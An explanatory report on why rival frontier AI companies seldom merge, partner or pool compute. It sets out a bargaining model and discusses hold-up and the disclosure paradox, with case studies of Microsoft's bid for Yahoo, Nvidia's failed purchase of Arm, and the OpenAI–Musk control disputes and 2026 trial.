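# Why competing AI companies decline to merge, partner or share infrastructure

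## When it pays rivals to combine, and when it does not

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. In late 2026, a few American and a few Chinese companies do this. Much of their work overlaps, since each trains its own models, fills data centres with similar chips and sells to many of the same customers. Leaders of these companies have said that racing one another is dangerous and expensive. Yet the companies rarely merge or keep a close partnership for long, and they do not pool their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models).

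Economists say two owners combine their businesses when the whole is worth more to them than the parts. The decision therefore depends heavily on what each owner believes its own business is worth. For AI companies, those beliefs involve enormous sums and are hard to test.

### The companies and what they compete for

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and held shares and share rights worth about $167bn at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Investors put $11bn into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25tn in early November 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026); OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5tn. Microsoft owned about 27% after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, according to Chambers'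 *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership*, but OpenAI has issued a great deal of new stock since then. In February 2026 alone, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50bn from Amazon and $30bn each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.5tn. Amazon then held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, but neither stake carries a vote, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). The seven founders kept control through a company of their own. Shortly before the listing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) put that company's expected share of the votes at 50.1%.

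The other leading American developers are part of larger businesses. Google owns Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and Meta runs its own AI division. SpaceX owns both xAI, which makes Grok, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, as Sharp noted in *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.765tn, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, but that figure also includes its rocket and satellite businesses. In China, Alibaba develops its Qwen models in-house, and DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer.

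The AI companies all want customers, researchers, compute and investors' money. Customers can switch easily, and corporate IT departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026). Few researchers have trained a frontier model, and the companies hire them from one another. The companies must order compute years ahead. OpenAI had more than $665bn of chip and data-centre commitments by July 2026, according to a report relayed by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Anthropic has promised Google at least about $121.3bn up to July 2033 and Amazon at least $110bn up to April 2036.

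Competition for investors is unusual because the same companies often back rival labs. Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic, also owned roughly 5% of OpenAI by the end of July 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Anthropic's share prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

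### From loose cooperation to merger

The more closely rivals cooperate, the more freedom both sides generally give up. In a loose arrangement, companies share safety findings, such as a trick that makes a model ignore its rules or a dangerous ability discovered in testing. A company that shares a finding gives up some secrecy and may hurt its reputation, and the company that receives it can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem.

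API access lets a company use another company's model over the internet, under that company's terms. The seller can withdraw this access after the buyer has built a product on it. The seller also risks distillation, in which another model is trained on its model's outputs and can cheaply copy some of its abilities. A rival that resells the access also learns what customers pay. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The prospectus says these arrangements give the three companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

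A company that rents out computing power gives up chips it could have used for its own models. The tenant pays for them and, because large contracts run for years, loses some of its freedom to switch suppliers. Rivals still make these deals. SpaceX rents computing power to Google and Anthropic, both of which compete with Grok (Lange, *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, 2026). Selling to an AI company can bring in a lot of revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10bn of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the total.

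Under a licence, the licensee receives the technology itself. Microsoft, for example, keeps rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to Chambers. The licensor cannot take back what the licensee's engineers have learnt. The licensee pays for technology that soon becomes outdated, and the licensor may sell the same technology to others. An exclusive partnership addresses the risk of such sales with a contract term that bars a company from buying from, or selling to, its partner's competitors. A company that accepts this term gives up its alternatives, and so loses much of its bargaining power when the partners next disagree.

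In a joint venture, two companies set up a third that they both own, and put staff, money and technology into it. They give up sole control of that activity but remain rivals in everything else, so each has some reason to keep its best people for its own business. A merger ends the rivalry altogether. The owners exchange their stake in their own company for cash or a share of the combined company, one set of leaders steps aside, and the old companies are hard to restore if the result disappoints.

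Shareholdings like Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic don't fit on this scale, because they tie one company's fortunes to a rival's without transferring control. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, reads such stakes as hedges by technology companies that doubt their own AI work, and adds that the buyers stop short of control only because control would raise red flags with regulators. Amazon's conduct gives this some support. It holds notes that would lift its stake in Anthropic to 23.6% if it converted them all, but it chose not to waive a cap that prevents this. Still, "only" looks too strong, because Anthropic's founders had reasons of their own for arranging the votes so that no investor could buy control.

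### The bargaining condition

Suppose two companies are in a race where the winner gains V and the loser gains nothing. The first company believes it will win with probability p1, and the second believes it will win with probability p2. Their stand-alone values, meaning what their owners believe they are worth if they stay independent, are then p1V and p2V.

If the two combine, they hold the prize between them whichever would have won it. They also get S, the gain from combining: whatever the two have together beyond what they have apart. The combined company is therefore worth V + S. Out of that sum the deal must give both groups of owners at least what they expect from staying apart, and it must also make up for c, the money value that the departing leader puts on being in control. So a deal is possible only if V + S is at least p1V + p2V + c, which rearranges to:

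S ≥ (p1 + p2 − 1)V + c

If V is $1,000bn, S is $100bn, c is zero and each company puts its own chances of winning at 65%, the seller will not accept less than $650bn. The buyer expects $650bn without a deal and $1,100bn with one, so it will not pay more than $450bn. No price works, because the gain from combining is $100bn and would have to be at least $300bn. If each company puts its chances at 50%, the seller will accept anything above $500bn and the buyer will pay up to $600bn, which leaves $100bn to share. When both companies give the same estimate, a deal is possible only if that estimate is no higher than 55%.

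Changing the payment terms would not make the first case work. If the buyer pays in shares, each side wants $650bn worth of a company worth $1,100bn. Buyers and sellers who disagree about prospects often agree on a later payment that depends on results, but after a merger nobody can observe which of the two companies would have won.

A larger prize makes a deal harder only when the two companies' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, because V multiplies the excess, p1 + p2 − 1. At 50% each, the first term is zero however large the prize. In a race between two companies, two estimates of 65% cannot both be right. Much the same arithmetic explains why some lawsuits go to trial when a settlement would save both sides their legal fees. With a third rival in the race, the combined company's chance of winning replaces the 1 in the formula, and the obstacle is the amount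 by which the partners' separate estimates add up to more than that chance.

Outsiders cannot read p1 and p2 off a balance sheet, but the market's recent history would encourage almost any AI company to be this hopeful. According to Axios, OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, then Google led, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, though OpenAI then closed much of the gap in coding tools. A company that has fallen behind can point to a rival that was behind six months earlier. Investors also disagree widely. Expectations for Anthropic's value at listing had stood at roughly $2tn, according to Reuters, while one shareholder reportedly suggested something closer to $1tn, according to Deutscher. A gain of $100bn from combining is small compared with that difference of about $1tn. Venture investors have further reason to hold out for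 the high figure, because their returns come from a few huge successes.

The assumption that the loser gets nothing is too strong. Axios found that many people in the industry are betting that several companies can win. Investors who pay $1.25tn for OpenAI and $1.5tn for Anthropic in the same month seem to be making the same bet, unless they think the winner's prize is worth at least $2.75tn. If the loser gets a second prize, L, and a combined company would get both prizes, the condition weakens to S ≥ (p1 + p2 − 1)(V − L) + c, because the two sides now disagree only about who gets the larger prize. With L at $700bn, two companies at 65% each need a gain of $90bn, so the $100bn is enough. Overconfidence is therefore most likely to block a merger when people expect one company to take everything.

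The deal also depends on c, the value a leader places on control. At 50% each, a leader who valued control at more than $100bn would still block the deal. That figure would be absurd if only personal pride were at stake, but control at these companies also means deciding which models to build and when to release them. The people who would have to step aside also often hold the deciding votes. At Anthropic, for example, a bidder who won over every ordinary shareholder would still need the founders' agreement.

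S includes two kinds of gain. The first is lower costs, from doing one training run instead of two or using the same data centres more fully. The second is higher profit from weaker competition, because customers pay more when they can no longer play one company off against the other. US antitrust law, which governs agreements between rivals, restricts the second kind. If $60bn of the $100bn came from higher prices and a regulator's conditions removed it, the remaining $40bn would be just enough for two companies at 52% each.

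The formula also assumes that owners care only about money. Some founders started AI companies partly because they did not trust others to build the technology safely. A company that thinks its rival's success would harm the world will count that harm against any deal that hands over its models and staff, and may refuse at any price if the harm looks grave enough. But if both companies think the race itself is the danger, they can count ending it as part of S, which gives them more reason to combine. Proposals to slow down together draw on the same idea.

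### Hold-up and the disclosure paradox

Companies that cannot agree on a merger might settle for a partnership, but partnerships carry a risk that economists call hold-up. Once one side has made investments it cannot move elsewhere, the other can demand better terms. Suppose an AI company spends $2bn rewriting its software to suit one partner's chips. The new software will save it $3bn, but only on those chips. After the company has spent the $2bn, the partner raises its charges by $2.5bn. The company pays, because keeping $0.5bn of the saving is better than keeping none, and ends up $1.5bn worse off than if it had never rewritten the software.

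A company that expects hold-up will invest less, or insist on a long contract first. Long contracts also carry risks. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments "regardless of actual usage", and it warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Prospectuses list risks broadly, so the warning is not evidence that either supplier has done this, but Anthropic does depend on suppliers that sell competing products. The textbook solution to hold-up is a merger, because a company gains nothing by squeezing itself, but a merger must still meet the bargaining condition.

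The American economist Kenneth Arrow described a different problem in 1962, now usually called the disclosure paradox. A buyer cannot value a secret without learning it, and once the buyer has learnt it, they no longer need to buy it. Suppose a company has found a way to train models at half the usual cost and offers the method to a rival. The rival asks how it works before naming a price, but an honest answer would give the method away. A patent would protect some inventions, but AI companies keep many of their training methods as trade secrets, and engineers who learn a method under a confidentiality agreement will still know it if the deal fails.

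The paradox most obviously hinders licensing, but it also helps keep p1 and p2 too high. A company's best argument for its own chances may be an unreleased model or a method that nobody else has, and it cannot fully reveal either to a rival without weakening that argument. Each side therefore negotiates knowing all of its own best evidence and very little of the other's, and both can still believe in their 65% after months of talks. A demonstration helps somewhat, since a rival can measure what a model does without learning how its maker trained it, but the rival learns much less about how soon the next model will be ready.

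## Two older technology mergers that failed: Microsoft and Yahoo, Nvidia and Arm

AI companies that turn one another down seldom publish the figures they argued over, but Microsoft and Yahoo, both publicly traded, did so in 2008. They published Microsoft's offer, Yahoo's refusal and Yahoo's internal forecasts, which anyone can now compare with what happened. Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm collapsed in 2022, after buyer and seller had agreed on a price.

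### Microsoft's bid for Yahoo

In early 2008 Yahoo owned one of the world's most visited websites, a large email service and the second-largest search engine. Google had pulled far ahead in search, and advertisers had followed the users. Microsoft had a smaller search engine and wanted to combine it with Yahoo's to give advertisers a serious alternative to Google. It had suggested a merger a year earlier, but Yahoo's board had declined because it expected more from a reorganisation and a new advertising system called Panama.

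On 31 January 2008 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, sent a letter offering to buy Yahoo for $31 a share, half in cash and half in Microsoft shares. The offer totalled $44.6bn, and the price per share was 62% above Yahoo's closing price of $19.18. Microsoft (2008) published the letter the next day and estimated that the combination would bring gains of at least $1bn a year.

Yahoo's directors unanimously rejected Microsoft's offer on 11 February, saying it "substantially undervalues" the company (Fortt, 2008, *Yahoo’s forcing Microsoft to play hardball*). Yahoo!'s March filing, *Form 8-K* (2008), gave the forecasts behind that view. Management expected revenue of $8.8bn in 2010, after payments to partner sites, while the median forecast of six outside analysts was $7.1bn. The gap was proportionally larger for operating cash flow, which management forecast at $3.7bn and the analysts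 at $2.3bn.

Talks resumed in the spring. One person familiar with them told the Sun Journal that on 30 April Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder and chief executive, valued the company at $38 a share, though another denied that Yang gave a figure. Microsoft raised its offer to $33 on 2 May. Yang flew to Seattle the next day and asked for $37. The Register (2008) reported a letter in which Yahoo's chairman, Roy Bostock, said Microsoft walked away within hours and never discussed the price further.

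The two sides were then more than $5bn apart. At $33 a share, Microsoft would have paid about $20bn more than Yahoo's market value before the bid, and at $37 nearly $26bn more. Microsoft's published estimate of the gain from the merger was "at least" $1bn a year. If a gain of $1bn a year is valued at ten to fifteen times that amount, it justified a premium of only $10bn to $15bn. The gain could have been larger, and Microsoft may also have thought that the stock market undervalued Yahoo, but it still seems to have had little room to offer more.

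Ballmer decided against taking the offer directly to Yahoo's shareholders and trying to replace the board. In his withdrawal letter, which Microsoft (2008) released on 3 May, he wrote that he expected Yahoo to respond by giving some of its search advertising to Google. Yahoo's advertising engineers might then leave, and any buyer would inherit a legal problem because Google already dominated the market. A board can therefore stop a bid it dislikes by making the company less valuable to the bidder, even when many shareholders would sell.

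### The search partnership and the sale to Verizon

Fourteen months later, on 29 July 2009, Microsoft (2009) announced a narrower deal with Yahoo, a ten-year partnership in which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would supply all search results on Yahoo's sites. Microsoft also received an exclusive licence to Yahoo's search technology. For the first five years Yahoo would keep 88% of the search revenue from its own sites, and its sales force would sell premium search advertising for both companies. Yahoo expected its annual operating income to rise by about $500m.

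The merger had failed because the two companies could not agree on what Yahoo as a whole was worth. The partnership did not require them to agree, since Microsoft paid Yahoo a share of revenue that both sides could observe. Yahoo also kept its email, its display advertising and its independence. However, it came to depend on Microsoft's technology, which exposed it to hold-up. Microsoft gave it some protection by guaranteeing that its revenue per search would stay above an agreed minimum for the first 18 months in each country.

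By then Yahoo was in a much weaker bargaining position. Its market value was about $24bn, roughly half of what Microsoft had offered in May 2008, and its search advertising revenue had fallen 15% in the latest quarter, according to PBS (2009). Yahoo sold its main internet business to the phone company Verizon for $4.48bn in June 2017, according to Fortune's *Verizon Closes Yahoo Acquisition, Marking End of an Era* (2017).

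### Whether Yahoo's board was too optimistic

Microsoft had bid for more than Verizon later bought, which makes Yahoo's refusal look less absurd. In 2008 Yahoo also owned stakes in Asian companies, including a third of Yahoo Japan and 39% of the Chinese internet group Alibaba. In its March filing, Yahoo valued the listed holdings at $12.6bn, or $8.97 a share, and complained that investors gave it little or no credit for Alibaba's unlisted businesses. The board was right on that point. When the Verizon sale closed, the remaining company was worth about $50bn, nearly all of it in Alibaba and Yahoo Japan shares, according to Fortune (2017).

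That company, renamed Altaba, later sold its holdings and returned the money to shareholders. Altaba's *All Releases* lists a payment of $51.50 a share in September 2019, and Altaba (2021) announced another of $7.48. Together, the payments equal a return of about 5% a year on the $33 a share that Yahoo turned down. Shareholders who held on for more than a decade made money, but they could have earned as much by taking the cash and investing it cautiously.

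The business that Microsoft mainly wanted did far worse than Yahoo's board had expected. Yahoo's plan had needed revenue to grow by about 25% in both 2009 and 2010. Microsoft's offer of $33 a share valued Yahoo at about $35bn, excluding its listed Asian stakes. Verizon later paid $4.48bn for the business. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's figure also covered cash and Yahoo's stake in the unlisted part of Alibaba, but neither is likely to account for most of the difference.

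The forecast may have been reasonable when management made it, despite the poor outcome. The financial crisis of autumn 2008 hurt advertising everywhere, and no board could have been expected to plan for it. Management had presented the forecast to directors in December 2007, before the bid, so nobody invented it to justify a refusal. But analysts at the time expected growth of only 11% to 13% a year. The board had also given much the same reason for refusing in 2007, and Ballmer pointed out that Yahoo's competitive position had not improved since.

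Some large shareholders shared these doubts. Gordon Crawford, whose firm held 6% of Yahoo, said that Yang had "overplayed a weak hand" (Moritz (2008), *Yahoo discord heats up*). The investor Carl Icahn, who was trying to replace the directors, called the forecasts more than overly optimistic (Icahn (2008), *Text of Carl Icahn's letter to Yahoo! Inc. chairman Roy Bostock*), but he wanted a sale and so had reason to disparage the alternative. The share price is better evidence because it reflects the views of people with money on both sides. It fell 15% to $24.37 on the first trading day after Microsoft withdrew (ABC News, *Icahn Takes on Yahoo Board*).

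The best explanation for the refusal therefore seems to be over-optimism about the main business, combined with a sound judgement about Alibaba. Two other things may have contributed. The first is that the directors may have compared the bid with Yahoo's earlier share price. *The effect of reference point prices on mergers and acquisitions* (Baker, Pan and Wurgler, 2012) found that a bid's chance of success jumps by 4.4% to 6.4% when it rises just above the target's highest share price of the past year, after allowing for the size of the offer. Microsoft's bid had lifted Yahoo's shares only to their November level, so the directors may have felt that a 62% premium just returned what they had recently lost. An AI company that has raised money at a very high valuation could easily react the same way to a lower bid.

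The other possibility is that Yahoo's bluff failed, and it asked for $37 while privately willing to take less. Yahoo! (2008) announced on 12 June that Microsoft no longer wanted the whole company, "even at the price range it had previously suggested", which suggests that Yahoo's directors had raised the possibility of selling in that range. If they would have accepted $33 in May, the bargaining condition was met and the deal failed because of tactics. They may equally have changed their minds after the share price fell, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which happened.

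### Why the chip industry depended on Arm

Unlike Microsoft and Yahoo, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed on 13 September 2020 to a sale of Arm worth about $40bn. SoftBank and its investment fund owned all of Arm's shares, so there were no outside shareholders to persuade.

Arm, based in Britain, designs processors that other companies make and sell. Its most important product is an instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Software has to be translated into those commands before it can run, so a program prepared for one instruction set will not run directly on a chip that uses another. Arm also licenses ready-made designs for processor cores, the parts of a chip that carry out the commands. Customers generally pay a licence fee and a royalty on each chip.

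About 500 companies held Arm licences, including Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung and Nvidia, according to ETCentric's *FTC Files Lawsuit to Block $40 Billion Nvidia Purchase of Arm* (2021). Practically every smartphone processor used Arm's instruction set, according to JURIST's *US FTC sues to block Nvidia from acquiring foreign chip design provider* (2021). A phone maker that wanted to leave Arm would have needed new chips and new versions of its software, and would have had to persuade thousands of app developers to follow. The licensees could accept this dependence because Arm sold no chips and so had no reason to favour one licensee over another.

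Nvidia sold chips, and several of Arm's customers were its competitors. Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm complained to US regulators soon after the announcement, according to The Verge's *The FTC is suing to block Nvidia’s $40 billion purchase of Arm* (2021). A company may object to a merger because it would make a rival more efficient, so competitors' complaints should be treated with some caution. But these companies were also Arm's customers, and customers usually have little reason to oppose a merger that would bring them better or cheaper products.

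### What changes when a competitor owns the supplier

Suppose a chip company pays Arm $20m a year and competes with Nvidia. If Arm gave that company worse terms, some of its customers would switch to Nvidia, which would earn an extra $50m a year. An independent Arm would not do this, because it would risk the $20m and gain nothing. If Nvidia owned Arm, the combined company would gain $50m a year and lose at most $20m.

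Competition lawyers ask whether a merged company would have both the ability and the incentive to harm its rivals. Arm's customers had no easy alternative, so owning Arm would have given Nvidia the ability, and the chip sales it could take from those customers would have given it the incentive. Nvidia could have harmed them without refusing anyone a licence, by sending technical help late or steering Arm's engineers towards features that suited its own products. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also worried that Nvidia would learn its rivals' secrets, since licensees show Arm their plans long before a chip goes on sale.

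Nvidia did have a strong reason to treat Arm's licensees fairly. It was paying $40bn for a business that depended on licence income, and mistreating licensees would have driven some of them to look for another instruction set. The risk of losing them made crude sabotage unlikely, but it was less of a deterrent to small acts of favouritism that no single customer would leave over. AI companies that rent compute from a competitor face a milder form of the problem, because several suppliers offer data-centre capacity, while smartphone makers had no alternative to Arm.

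The bargaining condition leaves all of this out because it includes only what the two groups of owners gain or lose. Arm's licensees would have borne the harm with no say in the sale.

### How regulators review a merger

Such outsiders can raise their objections during merger review. In the United States, the companies in a large deal must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. If one of the agencies sees a possible problem, it demands more documents, which extends the wait, often by many months. The agency can then clear the deal, accept changes to it or sue to block it.

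The legal test comes from section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Because of the word "may", the agency has to show that harm is likely but can act before it happens. Reviewers usually study purchases of companies or their assets, so some critics suspect that large companies choose licence-and-hire deals, in which they license a start-up's technology and hire its leaders, partly to avoid review.

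The FTC challenged Nvidia's purchase of Arm on 2 December 2021, after a unanimous vote of its commissioners, according to Skadden's *FTC Sues to Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021). It filed the complaint with its own administrative court, where a judge hears the evidence and the companies can appeal to the ordinary courts. FTC (2021) alleged harm in three markets where Nvidia sold or planned to sell Arm-based products: driver-assistance systems for cars, networking chips for data centres, and processors for cloud computing.

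A deal of this size also needs approval abroad, and either Britain or the European Union could have blocked this one. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in a first review that the deal could harm competition in data centres, internet-connected devices, cars and gaming. On 16 November 2021 the government ordered a second, deeper investigation, which also covered national security, according to the CMA's *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*. The European Commission had opened an in-depth review on 27 October and paused it on 6 December to wait for more information, according to MergerLinks (2020).

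### The promise of neutrality

Nvidia promised that Arm would keep licensing to everyone and treat all customers alike. It also offered the CMA formal commitments about its future conduct (behavioural remedies). The CMA's *Executive Summary of the Report* gave three reasons for rejecting them: the contracts and markets were complex and still changing, the potential harm was large, and the commitments were broad and highly technical.

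A regulator could order Arm to license its existing designs to everyone at the same price, but it would be hard to write an order covering a design that Arm would only start in three years. It would also be hard to judge whether a rival got help late because Nvidia wanted the delay or because the engineers were busy. Someone would have had to supervise hundreds of contracts for as long as Nvidia owned Arm, and the people best placed to spot favouritism would have worked for Nvidia.

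The CMA did not rule out every possible commitment. At the end of a first review it accepts only commitments that clearly remove the problem, and a second review would have given it more time to consider them. Nvidia and SoftBank called off the sale on 8 February 2022, before that review had finished and before any court or regulator had made a final decision against the sale. They cited "significant regulatory challenges" (NVIDIA and SoftBank, 2022). SoftBank kept the $1.25bn that Nvidia had paid in advance and began preparing to list Arm on the stock market.

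Microsoft's bid for Yahoo failed within about three months because the companies could not agree on a price. Nvidia and SoftBank, Arm's owner, agreed on a price at the start, but their deal failed after 17 months because they could not get regulatory approval. Each buyer still got part of what it had tried to buy through a contract. Microsoft got Yahoo's searches, and Nvidia kept a 20-year licence to Arm's technology.

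## OpenAI and Elon Musk: refusals over who would be in control

Elon Musk and OpenAI's other founders fell out before anyone had to propose a price or notify a regulator. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2017 the founders tried to set up a company that could raise far more money than a charity, but they could not agree on who would control it.

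OpenAI (2024) published a selection of the founders' emails and messages in December 2024, while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose what to include and blacked out some passages, so the selection probably flatters the company. But the founders wrote the emails during the talks, which makes them better evidence of what each side wanted than anything either has said since.

### Why a non-profit needed billions

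In 2017, while training software to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI found that it needed far more compute than expected. Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led its research, told Musk in June that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips that train AI models, within two months. In July he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI labs, had about 100,000 GPUs; OpenAI had 600. Sutskever wanted 5,000, which would cost up to $12m to buy and up to $6m to run over the next year, and he expected spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought less than $10bn of hardware might eventually be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

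Donations were unlikely to cover such sums. Musk had urged his co-founders to announce $1bn of funding at the launch and had promised to provide whatever others did not. In March 2024 OpenAI said it had raised less than $45m from Musk and more than $90m from other donors (OpenAI, 2024). By the summer of 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk wrote that evening that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI".

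### Musk's terms and the first refusal

Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between him and OpenAI, told co-founder Greg Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%.

In mid-September Musk proposed appointing four directors himself, with three seats for Brockman, Sutskever and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that "this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or 16 members as investors and independent directors joined. With 16 members, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum.

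However, nobody could join the board without the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two of Musk's four directors could therefore have kept newcomers out, and his majority could have lasted as long as he wanted. He may well have meant to give up his majority, but his co-founders would have had to rely on his word. He wrote that he did not expect to fill his seats immediately, and that sensible boards almost never split on important votes.

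Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted anyway, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They still thought that working with Musk offered the best chance of success, and they were willing to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire. But they told Musk they would not accept "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had argued that they could always leave if they were unhappy, but they replied that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so leaving would no longer protect anyone. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive was so important to him.

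Musk answered nine minutes later. "Discussions are over," he wrote, and he refused to fund OpenAI any further until the others committed to staying.

The bargaining condition can explain this refusal only if c, the value of control, includes more than a leader's attachment to the job. Both sides expected to gain a great deal from working together, and Brockman and Sutskever had offered to forgo their own shares. Paying them more would not have helped, because Musk would still have had the same power over AGI. Different voting rules might have helped: if Musk could accept 25% of the votes eventually, he could perhaps have started with that many, but nobody suggests this in the published emails.

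The founders also had selfish reasons to refuse, since they would have had a boss they could not remove. In their letter, they admitted that they had been thinking about their own financial returns, but said that hoping for those returns had made them less inclined to argue about control.

### The proposal to join Tesla

In October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to give him two more board seats and to promise to stay for a fixed period and not to recruit colleagues for a new venture, but they never agreed. A few weeks later, Musk began to argue that OpenAI should merge into Tesla, where it would have a budget of $1bn immediately and more each year.

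Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017 record a discussion of the idea. Altman thought it would depend on how much they came to rely on Tesla, and Sutskever did not want to be "locked into" it. They had reason to fear that Tesla would exploit their dependence, since it would have owned the computers and employed the researchers. Brockman and Sutskever had also already said that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. OpenAI says that earlier in 2017 Musk had asked it to send a team to help fix Tesla's driver-assistance software, and that he then recruited one of the researchers, Andrej Karpathy, to Tesla.

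Refusing Tesla's money was easier because OpenAI could not yet have spent that much. Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150m for 2018, less than a sixth of what Tesla was offering, and said that more money would not make it move any faster.

The two sides also disagreed about OpenAI's chances on its own. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that the best future would come from a major expansion of OpenAI. Musk left the following month, saying he would develop AGI at Tesla, although he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." Because of this disagreement, control explains the Tesla refusal less completely than it explains the September one.

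In March 2019 OpenAI turned to other investors, announcing a for-profit arm that would cap their returns and that the non-profit would control. Microsoft invested $13bn over the next four years, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had sent Musk the announcement in advance, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

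### The bid of February 2025

By early 2025 Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI was planning to free its for-profit arm from the non-profit's control and give the non-profit shares in return. On 10 February a group led by Musk offered $97.4bn (the figure in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*) for the non-profit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale. By then, Musk's lawyers had told the court hearing his lawsuit that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI abandoned its plan.

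The bid could cause trouble for OpenAI even if it failed. A charity may not hand its assets to private owners for less than they are worth, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan. Control of OpenAI had no market price, so Musk's offer gave them a figure to compare with the plan's terms. If the non-profit had then given up control for shares worth $40bn, critics could have said that it was giving away $57bn. OpenAI could reply that a rival's bid, made partly to obstruct the plan, was a poor guide to value, but it would have had to justify any lower figure.

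In May 2025 OpenAI decided that the non-profit would keep control after all. When it completed the restructuring in October, the non-profit held a stake worth about $130bn, a third more than Musk had offered. His bid may have strengthened the non-profit's bargaining position, but the higher figure is not proof of that. Investors' valuation of the whole of OpenAI rose from $157bn in October 2024 to $500bn a year later, so the stake would probably have been worth much more by then even without his bid. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because Musk was bidding for control, which the non-profit did not have to sell.

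OpenAI sought documents about the bid, including any role Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played. A magistrate judge ruled in August 2025 that the request would have to wait. The next month the court ordered OpenAI to give Musk its planning documents for the restructuring, rejecting the argument that the documents could influence any future takeover bids by him.

### The trial of 2026

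Musk's 2024 lawsuit went before a jury in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He told the court that Altman "stole a charity" by creating a business that became "the main thing" at OpenAI. His lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his $38m in donations for a non-profit, then moved its staff and technology into a company that enriched the two men. Michigan Public also reported OpenAI's response that the donations came without conditions, that Musk had himself supported a for-profit company, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor.

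Brockman's notes were some of Musk's best evidence. In the entry of 6 November 2017, he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that taking the non-profit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says Brockman was considering what it would mean to accept Musk's October terms and then break them, and that he and Sutskever turned the terms down for that reason. That reading fits the passage about lying, where Brockman concludes that they cannot say they are committed to the non-profit. It fits the "morally bankrupt" remark less well, because OpenAI did create a for-profit arm without Musk 16 months later. But Musk had left by then, and OpenAI says it offered him shares.

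The lawyers made the two accounts sound more opposed than they are. Musk could have demanded control in 2017, and his co-founders could still have been not fully open about wanting a for-profit company without him.

In closing arguments, both sides asked the jury to decide whom to believe. Musk's lawyer reminded jurors that OpenAI's board had briefly removed Altman in 2023, while OpenAI's lawyer said that no document or other witness supported Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that under cross-examination on 30 April, Musk appeared to accept that xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models and called it "standard practice". If so, xAI was getting some of the benefit of OpenAI's work without having to buy the company or reach an agreement with it.

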